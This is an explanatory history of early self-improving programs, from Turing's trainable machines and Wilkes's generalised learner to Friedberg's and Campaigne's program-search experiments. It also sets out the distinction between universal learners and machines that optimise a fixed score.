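# Early proposals for self-improving programs, and the dispute between universal learners and machines that optimise a fixed score

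## What it means for a machine to change its own program

A self-improving program alters its own instructions, rules or internal numbers and performs better as a result. People have proposed such programs for about as long as electronic computers have existed. From 1947 the British mathematician Alan Turing, and after him the Cambridge computer builder Maurice Wilkes, called for a machine that a teacher could train in almost any subject. Other engineers of the period built machines that improved at one task, such as draughts, against a measure of success their designers chose in advance. The statistician I. J. Good later argued that machines able to design better machines would set off runaway growth, which he named the intelligence explosion. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes programs that edit parts of themselves moving from research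 prototypes into deployed systems.

### Instructions held as numbers

Early computers kept their programs where the machine could not alter them. To give the US Army's ENIAC a new job, its operators re-routed cables and reset switches, which could take three weeks (Copeland and Sommaruga, 2015, *The Stored-Program Universal Computer*). The Harvard Mark I read its instructions from punched tape. To repeat a block of instructions, its operators punched the block many times or glued the ends of the tape into a loop.

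In *Preliminary discussion of the logical design of an electronic computing instrument* (1946), Burks, Goldstine and von Neumann described how coding instructions as numbers lets a single memory hold both the instructions and the data they work on. A machine built this way, called a stored-program computer, can read and change its own instructions just as it can anything else in memory.

A program can change itself by doing arithmetic on its own instructions. In a toy machine, memory is a row of numbered cells, each holding a three-digit number. When the machine treats a cell as an instruction, the first digit gives the operation and the other two give the cell to operate on. The digit 1 means "add to the running total", so if cell 20 holds 150, the machine adds the contents of cell 50 to the total when it reaches cell 20. A few steps later the program fetches 150 from cell 20 as an ordinary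 number, adds one, and puts 151 back. When it returns to cell 20, the instruction adds the contents of cell 51. Repeating this through cell 99 sums fifty numbers with a single add instruction. If the program then adds one again, 199 becomes 200, and the machine performs whatever operation the designers gave to the digit 2.

Burks and colleagues wanted a machine to be able to change its own instructions so that it could look up values in tables. The place of the right entry depends on an earlier result, so the machine must write that result into the instruction that fetches the entry. They had in mind changes to the address, the part of an instruction that names a memory cell. Von Neumann's draft design of 1945 had allowed only this kind of change, because a tag on each instruction protected everything except the address. Turing's design of the same year had no such protection. His programs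 did arithmetic on whole instructions, and Copeland and Sommaruga credit him with already seeing that one program could manipulate another. Storing a program does not by itself allow the machine to change it. From 1948 ENIAC ran from coded instructions set by hand on racks of switches, which the machine could read but not rewrite.

The toy program does not learn, though. Its programmer foresaw every value that cell 20 would take, and after a thousand runs it will sum the list exactly as it did on the first. Storing a program in memory makes it easy for the program to modify itself, but gives no reason to prefer one modification to another.

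### Three depths of change

Broadly, self-modification means that a program changes its own instructions, rules or parameters, either while it runs or between runs. Some of these changes have much larger effects than others.

The shallowest kind of change is adjusting parameters, the numbers a program uses to make choices. A draughts program might count a king as worth 1.5 ordinary pieces, lose a few games, and lower the figure to 1.4. Its instructions stay the same, as does the rule for when and how much to adjust a figure. Most machine learning works this way, with far more parameters. Ren and colleagues place two famous early systems in this category, Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron (an early neural network) and Arthur Samuel's draughts program. They decline to call these systems self-improving because their learning procedures never changed, even though their behaviour got better. This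 is a strict usage, and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who co-wrote the survey, has a stake in it. He has long worked on machines that change their own learning procedures, and the survey dates concrete self-improvement algorithms from his work of 1987.

Some improvement falls short even of this. A language model may give better answers if it runs for longer, or if it produces twenty answers and returns the most common one. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates such gains from those that come from changing the model's state. The extra computation typically leaves no lasting change in the model.

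Rewriting the program goes deeper. The draughts program might acquire a new routine for spotting traps, one that its designer never wrote. Modern systems offer a less tidy case. Ren and colleagues describe an agent, a program built round a language model that takes actions towards a goal, as a pair:

A_t = (θ_t, Σ_t)

Here θ stands for the parameters of the language model and Σ for the scaffold around it, meaning its standing instructions, memory, tools and control logic. The subscript t marks the moment. One step of improvement is then

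A_{t+1} = U(A_{1:t}, E)

where E is the evidence that the agent produces by running, such as successes, errors and proposed edits, and U is the procedure that turns this evidence, together with the agent's earlier versions, into a new version. If U changes θ and leaves Σ alone, the agent has adjusted its parameters. If U edits the control logic in Σ, the agent has rewritten part of its program.

U has no subscript because the same procedure does the updating in every round. The deepest change is to rewrite that procedure too, so that round t produces both a new agent and a new way of making the next one. In their survey, Ren and colleagues write that the operator "can become part of its own operand", which happens when the agent stores an updating routine inside itself, where later updates can change it.

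Recursive self-improvement is improvement at this depth in which each gain makes the system better at producing the next. Suppose a program scores 100 and a fixed procedure adds 10 points a round. After fifty rounds, the program scores 600. If each round also makes the procedure 10% more productive, the gains are 10, 11, 12.1 and so on, and the score after fifty rounds is about 11,700.

The definition does not guarantee this kind of growth. The remaining improvements can get harder to find faster than the procedure gets better at finding them. A score that starts at 100 and rises by 10, 5, 2.5 and so on never reaches 120, even if each gain makes the next one easier than it would otherwise have been. A program can also make its own learning rule worse by rewriting it. Good's intelligence explosion is therefore a further claim about how fast the returns grow, and it needs its own evidence.

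The depths of self-modification are also not sharply separated, because a stored program is itself data. A change of software is only a change of data to someone who counts just the wiring as the machine, but it is a rewriting of the machine to someone who counts the software. If the program being revised is the one that makes the revisions, the reviser changes too. Anyone describing how deeply a system modifies itself should therefore say what stays the same.

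### Running any program and finding the right one

In 1936 Turing described an abstract device, now called a Turing machine, whose behaviour follows from a finite table of rules. Some of these machines are universal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing* describes a universal machine as one whose table is complex enough for it to read the tables of other machines and do what they would have done. It can therefore compute anything that any other Turing machine can. Ordinary computers are practical versions of a universal machine, except that their memory is limited.

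A universal machine with enough memory can run any program it is given, but this does not guarantee that it can learn every task. If a program for translating Russian exists, the machine can run it, but being universal does not help the machine find it.

Turing's construction suggests a way to search. He coded each table as a number, so all possible programs form one ordered list, and a machine could in principle work through the list until something passed the test. But the list is too long for this to be practical. A program of 100 bits is a string of 100 zeros and ones, and there are 2^100 such strings, or about 1.27 × 10^30. A machine that tried a billion every second would need some 40 trillion years to get through them, nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe. Each further bit doubles the time. A 100-bit program would fill only two and a half words of the memory that Burks and colleagues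 planned in 1946. The whole memory, about 4,000 words of 40 bits, could hold so many different patterns that their number has more than 49,000 digits.

A searcher also cannot rule out every bad program by inspection, because Turing proved that no machine can decide, for every program in the list, whether it will go on printing digits for ever. The searcher has to run candidates and stop them after a while, at the risk of stopping the right one too early.

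Examples of the task quickly reduce the number of candidate programs. If each yes-or-no example ruled out half the remaining programs, 100 examples would leave only one of the 2^100. A learner may therefore have enough data and still struggle to find the remaining program without trying the others. After only 60 examples, about a trillion programs would remain, which would all agree on the examples so far but split evenly over the next case. A learner has to favour some of these programs over others, and the assumptions that make it do so are its inductive bias. Mathematicians later used proofs to study whether any one bias can serve for every task.

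The difficulty of the search depends heavily on what the test reports. If it reported how many of the 100 bits were right, the machine could flip one bit at a time, keep each flip that raised the count, and find the program after at most 100 flips. If the test reports only success or failure, the machine may have to go through the whole list. Most real tasks lie between these extremes but tend toward the second, because a single wrong bit can ruin an otherwise correct program. Working out which of many steps or instructions contributed to a success or failure is called the problem of credit assignment, and almost everyone who tried to build these machines struggled with it.

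Ren and colleagues attribute the slow progress of earlier self-improving systems partly to the need to search through assembly-like code (instructions close to the machine's own) or raw network weights. A modern language model can propose changes in ordinary language, which drastically shrinks the search. This advantage comes from the strong inductive bias the model acquired by training on a great mass of existing material, not from the universality of the computer it runs on, which the machines of the 1950s already had within the limits of their memory.

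### Range and score

A universal learner is a machine that would learn any learnable pattern or task from experience, with nothing specific to the task built in. A fixed-score optimiser is a machine that changes itself to raise a score it is not free to change. The score is the number the machine uses to judge a result. Writers on games call it an evaluation function, and decision theorists call it a utility function.

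Whether a machine is a universal learner is a separate question from whether it optimises a fixed score, though people on both sides of the dispute have often argued as if the two were opposites. Universality concerns how many kinds of task the machine can learn. Whether the score is fixed depends on who sets it and whether anyone, including the machine, can change it afterwards.

A draughts program that adjusts its piece values to win more games has a narrow range and a fixed score. A heating controller that learns how long a house takes to warm up also has a narrow range, but its owner can change the target every evening.

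AIXI, a mathematical ideal that Marcus Hutter published in 2000, is among the most general proposals. It describes the best possible decision-maker for any environment that a computer could generate, and it always maximises a reward that it does not choose. No computer can run it, and Ren and colleagues treat it as an upper bound. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design of 2003, can rewrite every part of itself, including the parts that propose rewrites and prove theorems about them. But it adopts a rewrite only if it can first prove that the change will raise its expected future reward. A machine can therefore be a general learner and rewrite its own improver while still optimising a single score.

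Turing proposed to train his machine partly by reward and punishment. A teacher using this method can change what earns reward from day to day, praising arithmetic on Monday and chess on Tuesday. Yet the machine may follow the same rule all week, which is to do more of whatever brings reward. Whether such a machine has a fixed score depends on whether "score" means the reward signal or the things the teacher rewards, and much of the later argument depends on which of these a writer had in mind.

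## Turing and Wilkes ask for a machine that can be taught anything, 1947–1953

On 20 February 1947 Turing lectured to the London Mathematical Society on the Automatic Computing Engine, a computer he was designing for Britain's National Physical Laboratory. Towards the end he addressed the common complaint that computers can only do what people instruct them to do. Copeland and Proudfoot, in *Alan Turing, Father of the Modern Computer*, call this the first public lecture to mention computer intelligence. The text was first printed in 1986, according to the bibliography *Turing Sources*.

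Turing accepted the complaint as a description of how people had used computers so far. He then asked his audience to imagine a machine whose initial instructions could modify themselves when there was good reason. After a while the instructions might change beyond recognition, but the machine would still do worthwhile calculations, perhaps the ones its builders had wanted but much more efficiently. He likened it to a pupil who had learnt from his master "but had added much more by his own work" (reprinted in *The Essential Turing*, 2004). He thought one would then have to call the machine intelligent, because nobody had foreseen its progress when they put the instructions in.

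Turing wanted a machine that learns from experience, and he said that letting a machine alter its own instructions provides the mechanism, though "this of course does not get us very far". His lecture set out conditions for progress but gave no method for choosing the alterations. He thought experimenters would need a memory of a few million binary digits, compared with the ten thousand million he guessed for the brain, and should begin with a limited field such as chess. They would also have to tolerate mistakes, because he held that a machine that must be infallible cannot also be intelligent. Finally, the machine would need contact with people, since even a mathematician with long training adds little to human knowledge, and Turing saw no reason to expect more of an isolated machine.

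### Random networks

Turing worked out some designs in *Intelligent Machinery* (1948), a report for the National Physical Laboratory. It deals with what he called unorganised machines, which start out largely random and acquire their organisation from a teacher. Teuscher and Sanchez recount in *A Revival of Turing's Forgotten Connectionist Ideas* that the Laboratory's director, Sir Charles Darwin, dismissed the manuscript as a "schoolboy essay", and that it was not published until 1968.

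The simplest is the A-type machine, a network of identical units. Each unit takes its inputs from two others, picked at random, and holds either 0 or 1 at each tick of a central clock. It holds 0 if both inputs were 1 at the previous tick, and 1 otherwise. Engineers call this operation NAND, and a suitable network of NAND units can compute any function of zeros and ones.

A teacher has nothing to adjust in an A-type network. Turing therefore designed the B-type machine, which has a small switch made of three units in every connection. In one setting the switch turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. In another it sends 1 whatever comes in, which in effect disconnects the wire. In a third it alternates between these two behaviours. A network of 100 units has 200 connections, so the switches add 600 units. Even if the teacher uses only the two steady settings, there are 2^200 ways to set the switches.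 Turing hoped that a teacher could organise such a network from outside by "appropriate interference, mimicking education". He claimed that with enough units and time, and the right starting conditions, B-type machines "will do any required job".

This claim is false for the machines as he defined them. A unit that receives signals a and b through two reversing switches computes NAND of "not a" and "not b", which is 1 whenever a or b is 1. If one switch is disconnected, the unit passes on the other signal. If both are disconnected, it always gives 0. Raising an input from 0 to 1 never lowers the output in any of these cases, or in any combination of such units. The network therefore cannot compute even "not a". Copeland and Proudfoot pointed out the error in 1996, in a passage quoted in Compucology's *Copeland and Proudfoot miss the mark*.

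The repair is easy. Copeland and Proudfoot proposed putting two switches in series, Teuscher and Sanchez added one reversing unit to each switch, and Compucology proposed instead leaving some connections without a switch. *Evolutionary Turing in the Context of Evolutionary Machines* (2013) also objects that simulating a universal machine would take infinitely many units. This objection is weaker, because Turing claimed only a universal machine "with a given storage capacity", and every real computer has limited storage too.

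A repaired network can hold the right program, but the teacher still has to find it. Teuscher and Sanchez bred populations of 50 repaired networks, each with 100 nodes, to sort twenty small dot patterns into Xs and Os. They first selected good wiring over 200 generations, then adjusted the switches. This worked, but adjusting the switches generally failed when the wiring was poor, and they could solve only the simpler problems they tried in a reasonable time. Turing proposed to leave the random wiring as it was, so his teacher might have no good switch settings to find.

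### Teaching by pleasure and pain

Turing used a different design, the P-type machine, for his own experiments. It is a Turing machine without a tape, and most of its table of rules is blank. Two input lines carry signals he called pleasure and pain. When the table has no entry for the machine's current situation, the machine picks an action at random, writes it into the table as a tentative entry, and carries it out. A pain signal cancels all tentative entries, and a pleasure signal makes them permanent.

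Suppose a machine passes through situations A, B and C, printing 0 or 1 in each, and its teacher wants it to print 1, 1 and 0.

| Step | The machine prints | Signal | Entry for A | Entry for B | Entry for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in situation A | pleasure | 1, permanent | blank | blank |
| 2 | 1 in situation B | none | 1, permanent | 1, tentative | blank |
| 3 | 1 in situation C | pain | 1, permanent | blank | blank |

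The pain at step 3 rightly removes the entry for C, but it also removes the correct entry for B. It would be worse if the machine had printed 0 in B and then 0 in C, because a teacher who rewarded the correct choice in C would also make the mistake in B permanent.

The teacher can avoid this form of the credit-assignment problem by giving a signal after every choice. If the teacher can judge only the complete sequence, the machine must go back to guessing whole tables at random.

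Turing ran the P-type machine by hand on paper. He gave it an external memory and organised it into a universal machine. Each instruction of the finished machine took two digits, p and q, from memory, wrote 1 − pq in another place, and gave the location of the next instruction. This is the NAND operation, which is sufficient for any computation given enough memory.

Turing found his teaching method a little disappointing, because it was not much like the way a child learns. He first ran the machine for a long time under constant pain and watched thousands of its actions, until he could tell from them which situation it was in. He then worked out what its table should contain, and gave pain for wrong choices and pleasure for right ones until the machine's table matched his. The teacher therefore had to know the finished program in advance, and used the signals only to enter it slowly into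 the machine.

Turing began working on methods closer to schooling but found them too laborious without a computer. He had also hoped to see old routines become parts of new ones. For example, a machine that had learnt to add would later learn to multiply by repeated addition, using the same table entries for the adding. He could describe in some detail how this might happen, but his experiments were too small to show it. Such reuse would let earlier lessons reduce the work needed for later ones, which recursive self-improvement also requires.

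In the report, Turing distinguished discipline from initiative. Discipline is doing exactly as instructed, and a universal machine has it in the most extreme form. A teacher cannot communicate with a machine that lacks it. He defined initiative only as whatever else intelligence needs. His typical example was a problem of the form "find a number n such that …", which requires a search. One could start with a disciplined computer and let it make more and more of its own decisions, or start with an unorganised machine and try to teach it discipline and initiative together. Turing thought both approaches were worth attempting, although his P-type experiment had produced only discipline.

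### The child machine

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) gave a practical reason for teaching machines rather than programming them. He guessed that a program able to pass for a person in written conversation would need about a billion binary digits. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. Sixty people working at that rate could finish the program in fifty years if they threw nothing away, and he thought a quicker method was desirable.

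His alternative was to write a program that simulates a child's mind and then educate it. In a passage that *Intelligence in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reproduces, he compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". He did not expect the first child machine to be good, and left it to the experimenter to improve the design by teaching one machine, seeing how well it learned, and then trying another. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material, changes to it as mutations, and the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He expected it to go faster than evolution because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a remedy.

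The 1950 paper relied less on reward and punishment than the P-type machine had. Turing argued that if a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of them given. In modern terms, each signal carries at most one bit. His example was a child learning a poem by heart through guesswork and being hit for every wrong guess. He wanted a second, "unemotional" channel through which the teacher could give orders in a symbolic language. He left open whether the child machine should be as simple as possible or start with a complete system of logical inference.

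Turing also answered a puzzle about how a machine can learn. Learning seems to change a machine's rules, but those rules describe how it will react whatever happens to it, so they can never change. Turing agreed that the complete rules never change, but said that learning changes less ambitious rules, which hold only for a while. He drew a parallel with the United States Constitution, presumably because it stays in force while Congress passes and repeals laws under it. In the P-type machine, learning changes the entries in the table but not the rule that pain cancels tentative entries and pleasure makes them permanent.

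This removes the contradiction, but it also makes what a machine can learn depend on the rules that stay the same. In principle those rules can be very permissive, as a universal machine's are.

By 1951 Turing had a strict view of what counted as teaching. He wrote that a teacher could easily arrange a machine's experiences to build up a structure he had already chosen, but that this would be "a gross form of cheating", almost as bad as hiding a man inside the machine (quoted in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, 2024). His own training of the P-type machine fails this standard. He had more or less conceded this in 1950, when he said that he had taught a child machine a few things, but by a method too unorthodox to count as a real success.

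### Oettinger's programs and Wilkes's objection

Anthony Oettinger, a recent Harvard graduate, came to Cambridge in 1951 to work under Wilkes, whose laboratory had built the EDSAC computer. Wilkes gave him Turing's 1950 paper, and Oettinger set out to make a machine simulate learning. *Programming a digital computer to learn* (Oettinger, 1952) describes two programs that ran on EDSAC. Copeland and Proudfoot credit Oettinger with the first program capable of learning.

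One program simulated a child sent out shopping. When asked for an article it had not met before, it tried simulated shops until it found one that stocked it, and recorded some of the other goods it came across on the way. When asked for the same article again, it went straight to the right shop. Oettinger claimed that the program would pass a version of Turing's test restricted to the question of which shop stocked a given article. The program gained facts about its shops, but its method of searching and remembering never changed.

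He considered his other program, the "response-learning" machine, more general. Mendon-Plasek (2023), in *Irreducible worlds of inexhaustible meaning*, describes how it worked. The operator entered a number as a stimulus, the program printed a number in reply, and the operator entered another number to show approval or disapproval. Approval made the same reply more likely next time. Random fluctuations occasionally made the program produce other replies, which gave the operator something new to approve. Its habits also faded slowly, which left room for different ones.

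Mendon-Plasek values Oettinger's program because it could learn responses that the programmer had not fixed beforehand. But Oettinger himself called the final version of his paper "somewhat pessimistic" and wrote that he had hoped for better results.

Wilkes had seen the difficulty before Oettinger arrived. In *Can Machines Think?*, an article for the *Spectator*, he imagined a program that translates Morse code by comparing each incoming character with a stored list (Wilkes, 1951). It counts how often each letter occurs and moves the common ones to the top of the list, so it speeds up after a few sentences. If the messages switch to another language, it slows down, then speeds up again as the counts adjust. But it fails to adapt if the sentences alternate between two languages, because it keeps a single list for both. A programmer who had thought of this case could easily have allowed for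 it.

Wilkes's October 1953 paper in the *Proceedings of the I.R.E.* made the same objection to a program much like Oettinger's response learner. An operator could train it to favour a particular figure, but could not teach it to print different figures after alternate stimuli. The programmer could add that ability and any number of others, but would still not think of every lesson someone might want to teach. In Wilkes's view, the programmer had still programmed the machine's actions, only "at one remove".

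Wilkes wanted a "generalized" learning program that would let an operator teach the machine anything, whether or not the programmer had thought of it. He supposed that the program would modify and extend itself as it learned. He wrote that existing computers already had the means to do this, but nobody knew how to write the program, and he doubted that elaborating the learning programs of the day would produce it. He thought it would take "some entirely new ideas", and that progress seemed to have stopped for the present.

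Every learning program has an author who wrote its permanent rules, so if "what the programmer foresaw" covers everything those rules allow, no program could meet Wilkes's demand. A reasonable reading is that the rules should allow any lesson without being written for a particular one. Turing's P-type experiment partly achieved this, since its table could become that of a universal machine, but the teacher had to supply the answer. Wilkes wrote in 1951, when Turing's report was still unpublished, that he knew of no detailed suggestions for a generalised program. Later in the decade, Richard Friedberg at IBM had a computer search for programs without help from a teacher who knew them.

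In Wilkes's sketch of the lessons, the operator would tell the machine whether he approved of each reply, and the machine would keep modifying its program to obtain as many messages of approval as possible. It could be taught any subject, but it would always try to maximise the number of approving messages. If that number counts as a score, Wilkes's generalised learner is also a fixed-score optimiser. Wilkes remarked that the operator would need "sufficient patience", and Turing's point about how little each reward can convey suggests that the teaching would require a lot of it.

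### Shannon's four ways to learn

The paper printed directly after Wilkes's was a survey by the American mathematician Claude Shannon. Shannon (1953), in *Computers and Automata*, listed four ways in which a game-playing machine might learn:

- by trial and error, keeping what succeeds and dropping what fails;
- by imitating a more successful opponent;
- by a teacher's approval or disapproval, or by being told what its mistakes were;
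- by analysing its own mistakes and trying to draw general principles from them.

Turing and Wilkes had focused on approval and disapproval. Self-analysis comes closest to the program Wilkes wanted, because the machine would form principles its designer had not given it.

Shannon reported that engineers had built many game-playing machines that looked up each move in a table or calculated it from an exact formula, and a few that played by rules of thumb. Borrowing Mark Twain's comment on the weather, he said that everybody talked about game-players that learned but nobody did anything about them. Outside games, Oettinger's program already learned from approval, and Shannon himself had built a mechanical mouse that solved mazes.

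One of the rule-of-thumb machines, built by Shannon and his colleague E. F. Moore, complicates Wilkes's objection. It played Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. It treated the pieces as electric charges and moved at a particular point in the resulting field. When it moved first, it won about 70 per cent of its games against people, and it often surprised its designers with odd-looking moves that proved sound when they analysed them. It learned nothing from these games. A machine can therefore surprise its designers without learning, so surprise alone is poor evidence of the kind of learning Wilkes wanted.

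Games had a clear advantage for anyone who wanted to build a learning machine, because the rules determine who has won and the machine can work out its result without an operator. Arthur Samuel was already working on draughts at IBM.

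## The first attempts to make a computer write its own program, 1955–1961

In August 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. Their proposal introduced the term "artificial intelligence" and listed seven topics. The fifth was self-improvement, which they covered in three sentences. They expected a truly intelligent machine to do things best described as improving itself. They thought some existing schemes for this deserved more study, though they named none, and that the question could probably be studied in the abstract as well. Elsewhere they wrote that the computers of the day might be too slow and too small to imitate the higher functions of the brain, but that the main obstacle was people's inability to write programs that made full use of the machines they had.

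In the summer of 1957, at IBM's research centre in Poughkeepsie, New York, the Harvard medical student Richard Friedberg tried to make a computer write its own program. The Harvard Crimson's *Friedberg Finds Computer Shows Ability to 'Learn'* (1958) reports his argument that if a machine is ever to translate languages or practise a profession, people must either reduce these activities to an exact science and tell the machine precisely how to do them, or build a machine that can manage without precise instructions. He chose the second approach, which was close to Wilkes's call for a generalised learning program.

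### Herman, the Teacher and the Learner

Friedberg's experiment had three parts, which he simulated on an IBM 704. Herman was a very simple imaginary computer. The Teacher ran Herman's current program on a problem and checked whether the result was right. The Learner used the results of these checks to select which instructions Herman would try next.

Minsky describes the set-up in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961). Each program had 64 instructions, and the first program was random. A typical task was to compute the AND of two stored bits (1 if both are 1, otherwise 0) and put the answer in an assigned place. After each run, the Learner credited individual instructions in their fixed locations, making those from successful programs more likely to appear again. Friedberg described the principle as trying many programs and choosing, for each location, the instruction most often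 associated with success. The Teacher only had to recognise a right answer, unlike Turing when he trained his P-type machine.

Suppose, for example, that each success adds one point to every instruction's count and each failure subtracts one. Suppose also that location 12 holds "copy the first bit to the answer", the only instruction in the program that affects the answer.

- With inputs 1 and 1 the answer should be 1. The program gives 1, and the instruction's count goes from 0 to 1.
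- With inputs 1 and 0 the answer should be 0. The program gives 1, and the count drops back to 0.
- With inputs 0 and 1 the program correctly gives 0, and the count returns to 1.
- With inputs 0 and 0 it is correct again, and the count reaches 2.

If location 12 instead holds "set the answer to 0", the instruction fails on 1 and 1 and succeeds on the other three pairs, so its count also reaches 2. The counts therefore do not distinguish this useless instruction from the copying instruction, which is half of a correct program. With "set the answer to 0 if the second bit is 0" in location 13, the copying instruction would compute AND every time, whereas a program that always sets the answer to 0 can never be completed this way. The 63 instructions that did nothing also earn two points each.

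### Slower than guessing

Herman did learn some very simple tasks. Howard Campaigne's *Some Experiments in Machine Learning* (1959) reports that it made several hundred thousand errors before its first success on one of the simplest tasks Friedberg could think of. Minsky compared Herman with a search that writes a completely new random program after each failure, and Herman took about 1,000 times as long. If both figures refer to the same task, the random search would have needed only a few hundred attempts.

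The Harvard Crimson reported that the computer could "learn" from experience. Friedberg was more careful, telling the newspaper that the machine had succeeded, "but I am not satisfied by the way it came about". He thought he was about as close to his goal as the first man to notice that paper sticks to a comb was to discovering radio.

A machine with a memory could do worse than one without, partly because it changed its program one instruction at a time. In a program of 64 instructions, most may have no effect on the answer. Replacing one of these leaves the program's behaviour unchanged, so the next run tests nothing new. A search that starts afresh each time wastes far fewer runs on repeats.

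In *A Learning Machine: Part II* (1959), Friedberg, Dunham and North tried to speed the machine up by changing how it generated programs and gave credit. They compared it with machines that had no scoring mechanism and concluded that grading individual instructions can help a machine learn. Minsky reports that they also gave the system some useful instructions at the start, and that it still ended up "only a little worse than chance".

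These two findings are compatible. If guessing takes 1,000 trials, the machine without scores 3,000 and the machine with scores 1,500, the scores have halved the time but the machine is still slower than guessing. Friedberg and colleagues thought their comparison showed that success counts could be a basis for a learning machine. Minsky disagreed, because he wanted to see at least some results that were better than chance. In his view, each improvement had only made the search take larger and more random steps, so it behaved more like guessing. That explains why the later machines were faster than Friedberg's first one, but not why machines with scores beat machines without them, unless the scores also made the steps larger.

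The paper had one clearer success. Friedberg and colleagues treated debugging as a kind of search, and found that it helped to split a problem into parts and tackle them in order of difficulty. Minsky accepted this as progress but pointed out that the demonstration used no reinforcement.

Tom Kilburn, Richard Grimsdale and Frank Sumner at the University of Manchester also tried to make a computer write programs, and described their work in *Experiments in Machine Learning and Thinking* (1959).

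### Campaigne's runs and the cost of a second task

Campaigne, at American University in Washington, repeated Friedberg's idea with a different imaginary computer, and his numbers reveal more of what was happening. The machine could load a word from memory, store a word, reverse every bit of the word it was holding, or jump to another instruction if that word was positive. These four operations are enough to perform NAND, the operation from which Turing had built his networks. Most programs had 16 instructions, and the usual task was to copy a word from one place in memory to another.

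Random programs often go into endless loops, so Campaigne stopped any run that exceeded a set number of steps and counted it as a failure. Lowering the limit from 14 steps to four raised the median number of trials needed to find a successful program from 4,400 to 15,500.

In one experiment there were 2^96 possible programs, far too many to try one by one. The machine succeeded after a few thousand trials because the task was so easy that many programs could do it. Campaigne estimated from his results that about 2^84 programs would work, or one in 4,096 (2^12). The time a blind search takes depends on this fraction and hardly at all on the total number of programs.

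The fraction of programs that work shrinks very quickly when a program has to do two things. If one program in 4,096 does the first task, and one in 4,096 of those also does the second, only one in about 16.8 million does both. Campaigne applied the same reasoning to Friedberg's machine, which had made several hundred thousand errors before learning one task. Learning two such tasks together would take several hundred thousand times as long, perhaps a million computer hours, or about 114 years.

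This estimate assumes that success at one task does not help with the other. Campaigne hoped to avoid the multiplication by building each new trial from lines taken from two programs that had already succeeded, "much as genes are taken from chromosomes". He had not yet tried this method, but it might reduce the number of trials to the sum of those needed for each task separately, or about 8,000 in the example above.

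He did compare three ways of changing a program after a failure:

| What the machine changed after a failure | Trials before it learned the task |
|---|---|
| The whole program | about 2,500 |
| One instruction, taking each in turn | about 6,000 |
| One instruction, chosen by success counts | over 100,000 |

In Campaigne's tests, using the success counts gave much worse results than even changing one instruction at a time without them. This conflicts with what Friedberg and colleagues found but does not refute it, since Campaigne used a different set of instructions and a simpler scoring procedure. The result does fit Minsky's suspicion that the large random steps were helping, rather than the scores.

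Campaigne described the learning as abrupt, a "flash of insight", and his figures suggest that the program made little progress before the flash. He listed forty runs in which the program had room for only two instructions. The fastest was right from its first trial, the slowest took 3,198 trials, and the average was about 720. If every trial had the same small chance of producing a correct program, the slowest of forty runs with this average would be expected to take about 3,000. The spread is roughly what luck alone would produce, with no sign that a machine that had failed a thousand times was closer to succeeding than one that had just started.

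Programs didn't improve after they succeeded either, because the machine stopped changing a program once it passed the test. Campaigne tried to solve this with pairs of competing programs. When one had learned the task, the other had to learn to do it faster. This produced some improvement, but no more quickly than setting a high standard at the start.

### Why single instructions make poor pupils

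Minsky thought Friedberg's trouble lay in credit assignment, the problem of deciding how much each decision contributed to a result. If a machine wins a chess game after a million decisions, its designer can give each one a millionth of the credit only if the decisions contribute more or less independently. Machines for which this is true are correspondingly weak at solving problems. Minsky quotes the computer scientist Allen Newell, who doubted that the result of a whole game contained enough information for a machine to learn anything in the time available. Turing had made a similar point about how much a teacher can convey by rewards and punishments.

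The value of one instruction in a program depends on the others. The table below shows what happens in the earlier AND example when each of the two useful instructions is present or absent.

| Location 12 | Location 13 | Input pairs answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| set the answer to 0 | no effect | 3 of 4 |
| copy the first bit to the answer | no effect | 3 of 4 |
| set the answer to 0 | set the answer to 0 if the second bit is 0 | 3 of 4 |
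| copy the first bit to the answer | set the answer to 0 if the second bit is 0 | 4 of 4 |

A machine that starts in the first row gains nothing by changing any one instruction. It has to make both changes before its score moves. Minsky called this the "mesa phenomenon", after the flat-topped hills of the American Southwest. In difficult problems, he wrote, a small change usually makes either no difference to performance or a large one. A machine that searches in small steps therefore wanders on the flat and learns nothing. Minsky thought that for really difficult problems the greater difficulty was usually finding any significant peak at all, although many people supposed that the main danger was getting stuck on a minor peak when there was a higher one elsewhere.

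The scores might still help if they reflected the value of the copying instruction on the rare runs when its partner was present. Minsky showed that simple reinforcement schemes work by averaging, and here the averaging would take many runs. Suppose each location has 64 possible instructions, only one of them useful, and the other 63 in location 13 have no effect. With random partners, a program with the copying instruction in location 12 succeeds on average in 193 runs out of 256, while one that sets the answer to 0 there succeeds in 192. Distinguishing this difference clearly from chance would take about 100,000 runs with each instruction.

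Guessing is much quicker. A random choice for both locations is right once in 4,096 attempts on average. A wrong program passes three runs in four, so it takes four runs on average to fail, and the whole search takes about 16,000 runs. In this toy case, it takes longer to discover that the first useful instruction is useful than to find both by guessing. The example shows that careful record-keeping can make a search slower than random guessing, though this need not have happened in Friedberg's machine, whose scoring was more elaborate.

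Minsky concluded that credit for a working program belongs to groups of instructions that do a job together, such as subroutines. Campaigne had already written that success counts seemed inappropriate because a single line of code is not a unit. But he also saw that if the experimenter organised the program into suitable units beforehand, the answer would begin to look built into the method. This is Wilkes's objection again, since the units would reflect what the programmer had foreseen.

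### What would have made it work

According to Minsky, being able to tell which of two attempts is better does not by itself make a search faster than going through the whole list. The searcher also needs some reason to expect that programs similar to a good one will be good too. Whether they are depends on how one represents the programs and what counts as a small change. When the score rises smoothly with a set of numbers, a machine can test a small change to each number and move in whichever direction helps, and the work of finding that direction grows only in proportion to how many numbers there are. Herman could not use this method because its score did not change smoothly with the instructions in its memory.

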